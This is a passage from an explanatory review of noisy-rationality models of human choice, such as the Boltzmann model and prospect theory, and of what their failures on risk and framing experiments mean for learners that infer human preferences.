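Shubatt and Yang had people choose between phone plans for a customer with a stated data usage, and paid them according to how much they saved the customer. Each of the 662 problems had a correct answer, and some came up twice. People contradicted their earlier answer about 5% of the time when one plan was better or nearly better on every feature, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were largest. Mistakes, response times and stated uncertainty also rose with the size of the tradeoffs. These relationships stayed the same when the researchers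 controlled for the exact difference in value between the plans, so they do not simply reflect choices between plans of similar value.

If errors in the two answers to a repeated problem are independent, a contradiction rate of 5% corresponds to an error rate of 2.6%, and a contradiction rate of 20% to an error rate of 11%. For the same value gap, β would have to be more than 40% lower on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A single β fitted to both would predict too many mistakes on the easy problems and too few on the hard ones.

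This is a failure of the Boltzmann formula, but not of noisy rationality in general. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person choosing between two options still picks the better one more often than not, and the difficulty of the choice only changes how often. The model explains about 70% of the predictable variation between phone-plan problems.

With three options, however, the same kind of noise can favour a worse one. Suppose someone has no idea how a plain wine compares with a fine one, but can see that the fine wine beats a decoy. If all three values were random draws between 0 and 1, the fine wine, as the better of two, would be worth 2/3 on average and the plain wine 1/2. The fine wine is then the sensible guess, even when the plain one is in fact better. On this account, the attraction effect arises because people use an easy comparison to settle a difficult one.

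A simpler idea is to let β vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single number with a function β(s) of the situation, so that a person can be precise in familiar situations and erratic in confusing ones. The paper's only experimental result is a toy example on a grid. Lerner notes that the method needs several people who share a goal. With only one person, the data can't distinguish low precision in a situation from low stakes there.

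Letting β vary changes how often errors occur, but not their direction. A lower β can reduce the train's share to one half on confusing mornings, but never below that.

### Habits, and a distribution over policies

When the reward is known, the Boltzmann model cannot learn a habit, such as that of the person who took the longer walk to work four days running. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* proves this in general:

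P(next action | current state, all earlier states and actions) = P(next action | current state).

The model's distribution over trajectories matches that of a single fixed policy with random choices at each step, and such a policy has no memory. If the reward is unknown, the four days change the forecast, but only by raising the learner's estimate of how much this person likes long walks.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to policies instead of trajectories. The probability of a policy π is

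p(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. Each person draws one policy and keeps it, and the learner works out which policy it is from what the person does.

A simplified example with two routes shows the effect. Let a policy be a single number q, the probability of taking the longer route. Assume that most people have habits, so that before accounting for reward, values of q near 0 and near 1 are much more common than values in the middle. (The figures here use a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.2.) Then multiply this distribution by exp(−q), a mild penalty for the longer route. The model's probability that the person takes the longer route is 33% on the first morning, 79% after they have taken it once, and 95% after they have taken it four times.

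Real tasks have too many policies to list. The researchers trained a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list stands for a different policy. Training rewarded the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. The researchers then generated thousands of games from these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. They used no human data to train either network.

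The test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The data came from games of about three minutes between real people in three kitchens. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of them. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games in the same kitchens. A player sometimes made the same poor move every time a certain state came up. The policy distribution adapted to this, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a move the player did not make.

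An appendix makes the contrast less stark. Most of the recorded actions consist of standing still, so a model can score well just by predicting that. With those actions removed, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved but remained worse than those of the other two models. A version of the policy distribution that uses no information about the reward scored very well on the full data but poorly once those actions were removed.

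The researchers also trained artificial partners for each model of people and paired them with a simulated human player. Partners trained on the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained on the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. The researchers suspect this has more to do with the difficulty of training such partners than with the model.

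The policy distribution can represent any habit, but it does not predict which habit a person will have. Before the first observation, it still assigns higher probability to good policies than to bad ones. If most newcomers to a city underestimate driving times, the model must learn this separately for each one. It also assumes that people are usually close to optimal. The experiments used a given reward instead of inferring it.

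### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

A model that predicts the direction of an error needs an account of how the error comes about. Chan and colleagues organise such accounts around the Bellman update, a standard way to compute how good each state is. It starts from a rough guess V at the value of every state and improves the guess repeatedly:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r + γV(s′)).

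The sum is the Q-value of action a, computed from the current guess. A person who makes this calculation correctly acts optimally. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average gives a noisy planner. Each bias below changes a different part of the formula.

| Bias | Part that changes | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Discount factor γ | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the update |
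| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV(s′) | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + k·V(s′)) |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities P | P · exp(ω·(r + γV(s′))), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | Reward r | log(1 + r) for a gain, −c·log(1 − r) for a loss |
| Judging by the peak | Sum of r and V | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |

The side street from the Q-value example shows how these changes work. It takes 5 minutes plus, with equal odds, another 10 on a clear road or 30 in a jam, for an average of 25. In this version, the main road always takes 20 minutes, so it is 5 minutes faster on average.

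A myopic driver with h = 1 looks only at the first step, so they compare 5 minutes with 20 and take the side street. An optimist gives extra weight to good outcomes. With ω = 0.1 per minute, the perceived chance of a clear road rises from 50% to 88%, the side street seems to take 17.4 minutes, and the optimist takes it too. With ω = −0.1, a pessimist expects the side street to take 32.6 minutes and would avoid it even if the main road took 30.

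The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence chance events. In the formula, an n greater than 1 exaggerates the probability of the likelier outcome, so it has no effect at even odds. If the road is clear 60% of the time, the side street takes 23 minutes on average. With n = 5, the driver acts as if the road were clear 88% of the time and the side street took about 17.3 minutes on average.

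All these drivers except the pessimist choose the slower road, for different reasons. With Boltzmann noise added at β = 1 per minute, the optimist still takes the side street on 93% of mornings, while a Boltzmann model that uses the true times can predict at most 50%.

Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. With k = 1, a reward worth 1 now is worth 1/2 one step away, 1/3 two steps away and 1/4 three steps away. It loses half its value in the first step but only a quarter in the third, whereas an ordinary discount factor removes the same fraction at every step. The most familiar consequence is a change of mind, when someone plans to wait for a larger reward but takes the smaller one once it is close. The formula in the table does not produce this. It makes a reward of size R that is t steps away worth 1 / (1/R + kt). Moving two rewards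 closer by the same number of steps subtracts the same amount from both denominators, so their order never changes. To produce the change of mind, a model has to let the person make plans that their future self will not follow.

Loss aversion means that losses weigh more than equal gains. With c = 2, a loss of 10 has a value of −4.8, and only a gain of more than 120 outweighs it. Chan and colleagues note that changing the reward in this way is equivalent to solving the original problem with a different reward. A loss-averse person of this kind therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person with different tastes. Whether real people choose between gambles this way is an empirical question.

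### A free reward hides the failure

The equivalence between a bias and a different taste goes much further than loss aversion. Everything so far assumed that the learner knows the reward. A learner who is free to choose it can use the logarithmic reward that Rawat and Rust describe. For an option that someone picks with probability p(a), and for any positive β, it is

r(a) = (ln p(a)) / β.

Within one setting, the Boltzmann model with a free reward can reproduce any set of choice frequencies exactly, provided that none of them is zero, so no such set can refute it.

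The failure appears when the learner uses the fitted reward in another setting. In the sensible pattern for the buses, the commuter takes the car 1/2 of the time and each bus 1/4 of the time. At β = 1, a reward of ln ½ for the car and ln ¼ for each bus fits these choices perfectly and implies that the car is better by 0.69. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, the fitted model predicts that the commuter will take the car for 2/3 of trips, but the commuter takes it for only half, having always been indifferent between car and bus.

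The commuter with the false belief about driving times is a more serious case. Suppose a learner has attributed the 170 drives to a liking for driving. A display in the hallway then starts to show the true travel times, and the commuter believes it. In the learner's model, the commuter already knew these times, so the learner predicts another 170 drives over the next 200 mornings. But this commuter only wants to save time, with a β of 0.35 per minute, and so drives on about 6 of those mornings. An assistant that acted on the inferred reward would keep getting the car ready.

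Options that people never choose are a problem for the Boltzmann model even within one setting. The model infers utility from the logarithm of choice probability, which is minus infinity when the probability is zero, so a person who never thought of borrowing a bicycle appears to dislike bicycles infinitely. With a finite record, the inferred dislike is finite but very large, and it grows with each trip made without the bicycle.

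A reward restricted to a few features, as in the taxi study, cannot fit every biased pattern of choice. If travel time is the only feature and its weight must not be negative, the 170 drives fit badly from the start, which is a warning that something is wrong with the model. Adding a feature for driving itself removes both the misfit and the warning.

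## Which choices under risk contradict expected utility even when noise is allowed?

Choices between gambles are a strict test of noisy expected utility. The question states the payoffs and probabilities, so false beliefs about them are a poor explanation for a choice, and the same utility curve has to explain every answer. For some pairs of answers, no combination of utility curve and β fits both.

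### The common ratio problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known examples in their 1979 article on prospect theory. They put the two questions below to groups of 95 people. The money was hypothetical and in Israeli pounds. A typical household then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3,000 for sure | 80% |
| | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
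| Second pair | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so researchers call this the common ratio problem. Let u be the utility of a payoff, with u(0) = 0. If someone prefers the sure 3,000, then u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), so this person must also prefer the 3,000 in the second pair. This holds for every utility curve, but the majority switched to the 4,000.

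With Boltzmann noise, 80% choose the sure option in the first pair if β·g equals ln 4, or 1.39, where g is the gap in expected utility, u(3,000) − 0.8·u(4,000). In the second pair the gap is g/4, so β times the gap is 0.35 and the predicted share for the 3,000 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)), or 59%. The model predicts a drop because a smaller gap causes more errors, but the share stays above half because the gap has the same sign in both pairs.

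That calculation assumes that everyone has the same utilities and the same β. If people differ in both, the share choosing the 3,000 in the second pair can be as low as 56%. This happens when 12% of people always take the 4,000 gamble and the other 88% take the sure 3,000 with a probability of 91%, which produces the 80% in the first pair, and then pick the 3,000 with a probability of 64% in the second. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap between 56% and the observed 35%. If the true share in the first pair were only 71%, the bottom of its 95% range, the lowest possible share in the second would be 50%, while the range around the observed 35% ends at about 45%.

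If β can change from one pair to the next, noisy rationality assumes only that nobody picks the option they like less more than half the time. In the first pair, the sure 3,000 was chosen 80% of the time. People who prefer the other option take the 3,000 at most half the time, so at least 60% of people must truly prefer it. Under expected utility, those people also prefer the 3,000 option in the second pair and pick it at least half the time, so its share should be at least 30%. The observed share, 35%, meets that bound. The common ratio problem therefore rules out the Boltzmann model with a fixed β for each person, but not every model with random errors, and some researchers argue that noise alone creates the effect.

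### The Allais paradox

Choices in economist Maurice Allais's 1953 problem are harder to attribute to noise. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 72 people chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure amount. In the second question, they chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the chance of 2,500.

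Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first question gives the second question. The gap in expected utility is 0.34·u(2,400) − 0.33·u(2,500) in both. With a fixed β, each person must therefore choose the 2,400 equally often in both questions, so the share choosing it must also be the same in any group. The model predicts 82% for the second question, but the observed share was 17%. This time, the model fails even if β can vary freely. By the same argument as before, at least 64% of people truly prefer the sure amount, so at least 32% should pick the 2,400 in the second question.

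Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, repeated the test without stating any probabilities. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day's close. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| | Change below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe bet | 25 | 25 | 25 | 68% |
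| First question, risky bet | 25 | 0 | 75 | 32% |
| Second question, safe bet | 0 | 25 | 25 | 23% |
| Second question, risky bet | 0 | 0 | 75 | 77% |

The two questions differ only in the first column, where both bets within each question pay the same amount. The gap in expected utility between the bets was therefore the same in both questions, whatever a manager believed about the Dow, provided that belief did not change between questions.

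Here the same people answered both questions, which allows a sharper test. If errors are independent, someone who picks the safe bet with probability p switches from safe to risky with probability p(1 − p), and from risky to safe with the same probability. Switches in the two directions should therefore be about equally common, and neither should exceed 25%. But 53% switched from safe to risky, and the shares in the table imply that only 8% switched the other way.

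### Gains, losses and framing

When Kahneman and Tversky changed the gains in the first common ratio pair to losses, the preference reversed. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble. People who are risk-averse about gains are often risk-seeking about losses, a pattern known as the reflection effect.

Reflection alone does not contradict expected utility, because a utility curve that is concave above a person's current wealth and convex below it would produce the same choices. But the point where the curve changes shape would have to move whenever the person's wealth changed. Another pair of questions shows that this point can move even when wealth stays the same.

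One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending up with 1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure option, and in the second only 31% did.

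This is a framing effect, a change in choices caused by a change in the description. A curved utility function cannot explain it because the final amounts are the same under both descriptions. It could explain the choices of the person who gambles only with €1,000 in hand, where the final amounts differ. A learner that records only outcomes therefore has data showing opposite choices in what it represents as the same problem.

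### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was prospect theory. It treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p)·v(x), where w(p) is the decision weight and v(x) is the subjective value of x.

In the 1992 version, the value function is

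v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each further dollar count slightly less, and the 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, it gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.055, an even chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. Small chances count for too much, and certainty is worth far more than near-certainty.

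These parameters are medians from 25 graduate students who compared gambles with sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The students' median cash equivalents, the sure amounts they treated as equal to a gamble, show four different risk attitudes:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Median cash equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | risk-seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | risk-averse |
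| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | risk-averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | risk-seeking |

Tversky and Kahneman found this fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students, although individual answers were noisy.

The same parameters predict both majorities in the common ratio problem. If 3,000 has a value of 1, then 4,000 has a value of (4/3)^0.88, or 1.29. In the first pair, the sure 3,000 is worth 1 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.78. In the second, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34. The preference reverses because raising the probability from 80% to 100% adds 0.39 to the weight, while raising it from 20% to 25% adds only 0.03.

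Prospect theory needs noise too, because on its own it predicts that everyone makes the same choice. With Boltzmann noise and β set to reproduce the 80%, it predicts that 43% will choose the 3,000 in the second pair, compared with the observed 35%.

The theory fits the Allais problem less well. It gives an intermediate payoff the weight of receiving at least that much, minus the weight of receiving more. If the value of 2,400 is set to 1, the sure amount in the first question is worth 1 and the gamble 0.92. In the second question, the 2,400 option is worth 0.339 and the 2,500 option 0.346. The theory therefore favors the option most people chose in both questions, but the second difference is tiny. With a β that reproduces the 82% who chose the sure amount, the model predicts that 47% will choose the 2,400 option in the second question, but only 17% did. Some misfit is expected because the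 parameters came from other people and other gambles, but the theory explains which options most people chose much better than how large the majorities were.

To explain the answers to the framing questions, prospect theory must also assume that people treat the initial gift as already theirs. An even chance of gaining 1,000 is then worth only 0.77 times as much to them as a sure gain of 500, so they prefer the sure gain. For losses, they prefer the risky option because it hurts only 0.84 times as much as the sure loss. The formula does not specify the reference point, and someone who counted the gift as part of the prize would see the two questions as identical. A learner using prospect theory therefore has to find out or guess what each person compares outcomes with.

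### Do the old results hold up?

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used small samples and picked questions to expose failures of expected utility. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with hypothetical amounts scaled to local incomes. The original argument relied on 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of them replicated in the pooled data. Most effects on individual questions were smaller than in 1979.

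The contrasts in the Allais and framing problems matter most here, because expected utility with a fixed β predicts no contrast in either. Both appeared in every country. The common ratio contrast did too, but noisy expected utility also predicts a contrast there. The second pair now split almost evenly, with 51% choosing the 4,000 gamble and 49% the 3,000 gamble, so there was no longer a clear majority reversal. A mix of Boltzmann choosers could produce that split unless about 70% or more took the sure 3,000 in the first pair.

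The reflection effect was the weakest. One of its contrasts failed in the pooled data because people were indifferent between the options both as gains and as losses, so there was no preference to reverse.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could fit 91% of the pairs of answers. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because two yes-or-no questions have four possible answer patterns, and where the theory allows three of them, coin tosses would fit 75% of the time. Better evidence is that 47% of the pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, while only 9% fitted neither.

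### Ten thousand gambles

Questions designed to make the Boltzmann model fail can't show how often it fails on gambles in general. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles and paid participants according to one of their choices. They then trained neural networks that were constrained to the structure of a given theory but could learn its functions from the data.

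The expected utility network is the Boltzmann model with a learned utility curve. The prospect theory network also learns a probability weighting function. The least restricted network can combine all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way.

| Model | Problems with the majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with Boltzmann noise | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with Boltzmann noise | 82.3% |
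| Context-dependent network | 84.8% |

By this measure the Boltzmann model does fairly well, and prospect theory improves on it by less than one percentage point. Someone who only needs to predict which of two arbitrary gambles most people will choose therefore loses little accuracy by using expected utility. The learned weighting function overweighted small chances much less than earlier studies had suggested.

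Predictions of the exact shares improved most when the researchers let the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which makes the value "context-dependent". Further tests showed that most of this improvement came from letting the utility of a payoff depend on the payoffs in both gambles.

To make the result easier to interpret, Peterson and colleagues built a model with only two utility curves and two weighting functions, which a network blends differently depending on the two gambles. One of the learned utility curves is strongly loss-averse, and one of the weighting functions overweights small probabilities, as in prospect theory. This model predicted 84.2% of majority choices, almost as many as the unrestricted network. The results suggest that the classic biases are real but that their strength depends on the choice. Neither a single fixed set of prospect theory parameters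 nor a single β captures this variation.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers collected the data. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained a similar network on laboratory choices. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems but 17 on the online ones. Online participants split closer to fifty-fifty, even when one gamble was plainly better. Assuming that some participants guess and the rest choose with extra noise cut the error on the online problems to about 12 points. Peterson and colleagues had found some of the simpler theories' largest failures in problems where one gamble was plainly better, and had given those problems a separate rule. Some of the apparent effects of context may therefore be due to inattention.

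Laboratory data also show failures that prospect theory does not fix. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, ran a competition to predict choices between gambles. On 48 new problems, prospect theory had a typical error of 37 percentage points without noise and 14 with it. A model called BEAST had a typical error of 10 points. It combines expected values with simulated samples of what each gamble might pay, and assumes, among other things, that people avoid options they would probably regret. Random error is therefore a large part of any good account of these choices, but prospect theory is not the best available account of the rest. The later journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), recommends basing machine-learning predictions on behavioural theory even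 when data are plentiful.

Some individuals could still follow a simple noisy rule even if this doesn't show in averages over many people. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested this with 686 people from the same competition. The test used eight simple rules, such as picking the gamble whose most likely payoff is higher. Each rule either selects one of the two gambles or gives no answer. Seror measured how far one rule, or a few, could account for each person's choices, then compared the result with simulated choices from noisy models fitted to the same person.

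For 61.5% of these people, the real choices were significantly more concentrated on a few rules than noisy prospect theory could produce, and for 53% they were more concentrated than BEAST could produce. The first figure falls to 23% if the analysis also accounts for chance variation in which problems each person received, and the pattern was much weaker in two other datasets. The evidence that many people use simple rules is therefore suggestive and depends on the set of problems.

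### Small bets and large ones

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin published an argument that doesn't require a pair of contradictory answers. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If utility depends on total wealth, its curvature has to explain the refusal. Rabin proved that this person would then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

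A rougher version of the proof takes a few steps:

1. Refusing the bet means that the next $110 add no more utility than the last $100 did. A dollar in the upper range is therefore worth on average at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar in the lower range.
2. For a risk-averse person each further dollar is worth less than the one before, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least a factor of 10/11 over the whole $210.
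3. The refusal holds at every wealth level, so the same fall repeats every $210. Counting in units of today's extra dollar, even an infinite gain adds at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.
4. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least 10% every $210. A loss of $1,680, which is eight such steps, costs at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,400. That is more than any gain can make up for.

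Noise can't explain the refusals without this curvature. For someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard moderately risk-averse curve, the small bet is worth about $4.94. A Boltzmann chooser with this utility would therefore accept it more than half the time.

Prospect theory avoids the absurd conclusion because it explains the refusal by the extra weight people put on losses, not by a utility curve that keeps flattening. With the 1992 parameters, a person refuses the $100 bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds about $2,700. In line with this, the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

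Defenders of expected utility have attacked the premise that people would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano argued in 2006 that such refusals imply far more risk aversion than empirical estimates support, so the absurd conclusions are unsurprising. Rabin had partly anticipated this objection with examples that limit the range. An expected-utility maximizer who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

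James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the theorem applies to utility of total wealth, whereas expected utility theory also permits a utility of gains and losses. They are right, and such a utility can bend sharply at zero without implying absurd choices about large bets. But it cannot explain the Allais choices, because the gap in expected utility between the two options is the same in both questions whatever reference point is used. The defence also gives up the idea that only final outcomes matter, so a learner that adopts it has to infer each person's reference point as well as their utility curve.

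## Can random error by itself look like a bias or a risk attitude?

In the common ratio problem, most people took 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred the 4,000 gamble once both chances were a quarter as large. Random error accounts for part of that change. Reducing both chances shrinks the gap in expected utility, so people make more errors and the shares move towards one half. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that researchers can therefore infer little from such choices about a common ratio preference. A person with that preference would switch between the two pairs even if they never made a mistake.

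### The effect without the preference

Random error can make a group's majority switch from the safer option to the riskier one even if nobody's preference switches. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) give an example in an appendix to an earlier draft. Suppose 300 people face two pairs of options, each with a safer and a riskier option, and 200 of them prefer the safer option in both pairs. These 200 always choose it in the first pair, but in the second they can hardly tell the options apart and choose at random. The other 100 prefer the riskier option in both pairs and always choose it. The safer option then gets 67% of the choices in the first pair and 33% in the second.

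The example works only if people never err in one pair and guess in the other, and no single β produces both. A Boltzmann chooser who takes the sure amount 99% of the time in the first pair still takes the safer option 76% of the time when the gap between the options is a quarter as large. If the noise can take any form, as long as everyone errs at least as often in the second pair as in the first, the share choosing the safer option can fall by at most half. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, that share was 80% in the first pair, so it could fall no lower than 40% in the second. They observed 35%, which is within sampling error of 40%.

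McGranaghan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for valuations. Participants first stated the sure sum that was worth as much to them as, say, an 80% chance of $30. They then stated how large a prize would have to be for a 20% chance of it to be worth as much as a 16% chance of $30. The second question is the first with both chances divided by five, so anyone who maximises expected utility gives the same answer to both. Errors that are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it don't make one answer systematically higher than the other. Someone with a common ratio preference would give a higher answer to the second question.

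The experiment had 900 online participants and 15 combinations of chances. Prospect theory, fitted to the participants' answers to the first kind of question, predicted that the second answer would be $3 to $9 higher on average. According to the draft's appendix, the actual difference ranged from −$2.05 to +$1.00 and was negative in 12 of the 15 combinations. The published article concludes there is no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

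The combination with the +$1.00 difference was closest to Kahneman and Tversky's problem. There, 140 people gave a higher second answer and 104 a lower one. Seventy-nine participants also made the corresponding choices, with $20 as the smaller prize. Of these, 39% switched from the safer option to the riskier one and 15% switched the other way. Their average valuation of the gamble was almost exactly $20, so errors by people who preferred the gamble and by people who preferred the sure sum should have roughly offset each other. Noise alone does not easily explain why so many more people switched to the riskier option than to the safer one.

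A larger experiment by the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), 2,102 people valued 20 combinations of chances. A common ratio preference appeared near the classic numbers. It grew as the second pair's chances became smaller relative to the first pair's, and it vanished when the two pairs were most alike. Allais's problem also gave the usual result near its classic numbers, but the result reversed over much of the range. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory can explain this pattern.

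*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 143 experimental designs and found the usual effect in 59% of them, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10%, even though earlier researchers had mostly reused the classic numbers. Noise alone would produce a reverse effect whenever most people prefer the gamble in the first pair, because the share choosing it also moves towards one half in the second pair.

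Shubatt and Yang point out that noise can also distort valuations by compressing them, which can create apparent probability weighting and can hide a common ratio effect. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used choices instead and measured how long each one took. This let them separate preferences from noise without assuming a particular form for the noise. In their experiment, 115 students in Zurich each made the same 18 choices between gambles 11 times.

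Their method relies on the fact that people decide faster when one option seems much better. Suppose someone chooses A more often than B. Lopsided noise could produce this even if B is better for them, if it usually favours A slightly and occasionally favours B strongly. But then the B choices would be faster. If, for every response time, the person made at least as many A choices as B choices within that time, this explanation fails, and any model of the kind they consider must give A at least as high a utility as B.

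The test gave a clear answer in almost 90% of cases. It often showed that preferences reversed between the pairs, in both the common ratio and Allais problems. One set of questions was very close to the classic common ratio problem. It compared 16 Swiss francs for sure with an 80% chance of 21, then a 25% chance of 16 with a 20% chance of 21. Noise therefore exaggerates the common ratio effect and can create it when underlying preferences don't reverse, but a real reversal remains near the classic numbers.

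### Noise in reading the amounts and the odds

In all these models, the person values both options correctly and errs only when choosing between them. If this noise is symmetric, it can't make a single person choose the worse of two options most of the time. Noise in perceiving the amounts or the odds can, because a sensible person adjusts an unreliable impression towards what is typical, which biases their estimate in that direction.

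Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed a model of this kind in 2021. It applies to the earlier choice between €50 for sure and an even chance of €150 or nothing. The person in this example cares only about the average number of euros, so they would take the gamble if they perceived the amounts exactly.

1. The person registers each amount with a random error. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies or divides the amount, typically by about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm).
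2. From experience, the person expects amounts of around €87, which also vary by a factor of about 1.65. Since the impression is as unreliable as the amounts are varied, the best guess lies halfway between the impression and €87 on the logarithmic scale.
3. An impression of €150 becomes a guess of √(150 × 87), or about €114. An impression of €50 becomes about €66.
4. Half of €114 is €57, which is less than €66, so the person takes the sure €50.

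This calculation omits a small correction for averaging because the correction multiplies both guesses equally. Since the errors vary from one occasion to the next, the person takes the gamble only about 34% of the time. The Boltzmann model with reward measured in euros cannot predict a share below half.

In general, the person is indifferent when the prize is (1/p)^(1/k) times the sure amount, where p is the chance of winning and k is the weight on the impression. This weight equals σ² / (σ² + ν²), where σ is the spread of amounts the person expects and ν is the spread of the errors. With exact perception, k is 1 and an even chance must offer twice the sure amount. In the example, k is ½ and it must offer four times the sure amount. Only the ratio of the amounts matters, so the same caution applies to a choice between a sure €5 and a chance of €15, which gives another explanation of why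 people turn down small favourable bets.

The apparent risk attitude also depends on the setting. If the same person expects amounts to vary twice as much on the logarithmic scale, k rises to 0.8. The prize in an even-chance gamble then needs to be only about 2.4 times the sure amount, so the person usually chooses the gamble over the €50. In both settings, they are trying to get as many euros as possible on average.

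Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber applied a similar idea to probabilities in 2023. They asked people to value gambles and then say how certain they were of their valuations. Less certain people gave valuations that varied less with the stated odds. Enke and Graeber call this doubt about one's own best decision "cognitive uncertainty" and suggest that it pulls answers towards an intermediate default.

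Noise that pulls probability estimates towards a default can imitate part of prospect theory. Suppose someone moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50% and then values each gamble at its average payoff. They treat a 5% chance as 14% and a 95% chance as 86%, so they value a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $86, and the corresponding losses at −$14 and −$86. The median answers in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment were $14, $78, −$8 and −$84. In all four cases, the calculated value differs from the true expected payoff in the same direction as the median answer, without a curved utility function or any taste for risk. But the calculation assumes a default of 50%, and noise by itself does not determine where the default lies.

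### Lotteries without risk

If patterns like these come from the difficulty of valuing gambles, they should also appear in tasks that are equally difficult but involve no risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and the other 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box opened at random. The other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, paid the average of all 100 boxes. That average is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake.

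In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern, which includes undervaluing likely gains, was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

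Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, that they reveal little about tastes for risk, and that judgements about people's welfare should not accommodate them. By the same reasoning, a learner would be wrong to treat a person's undervaluing of likely gains as part of what the person wants.

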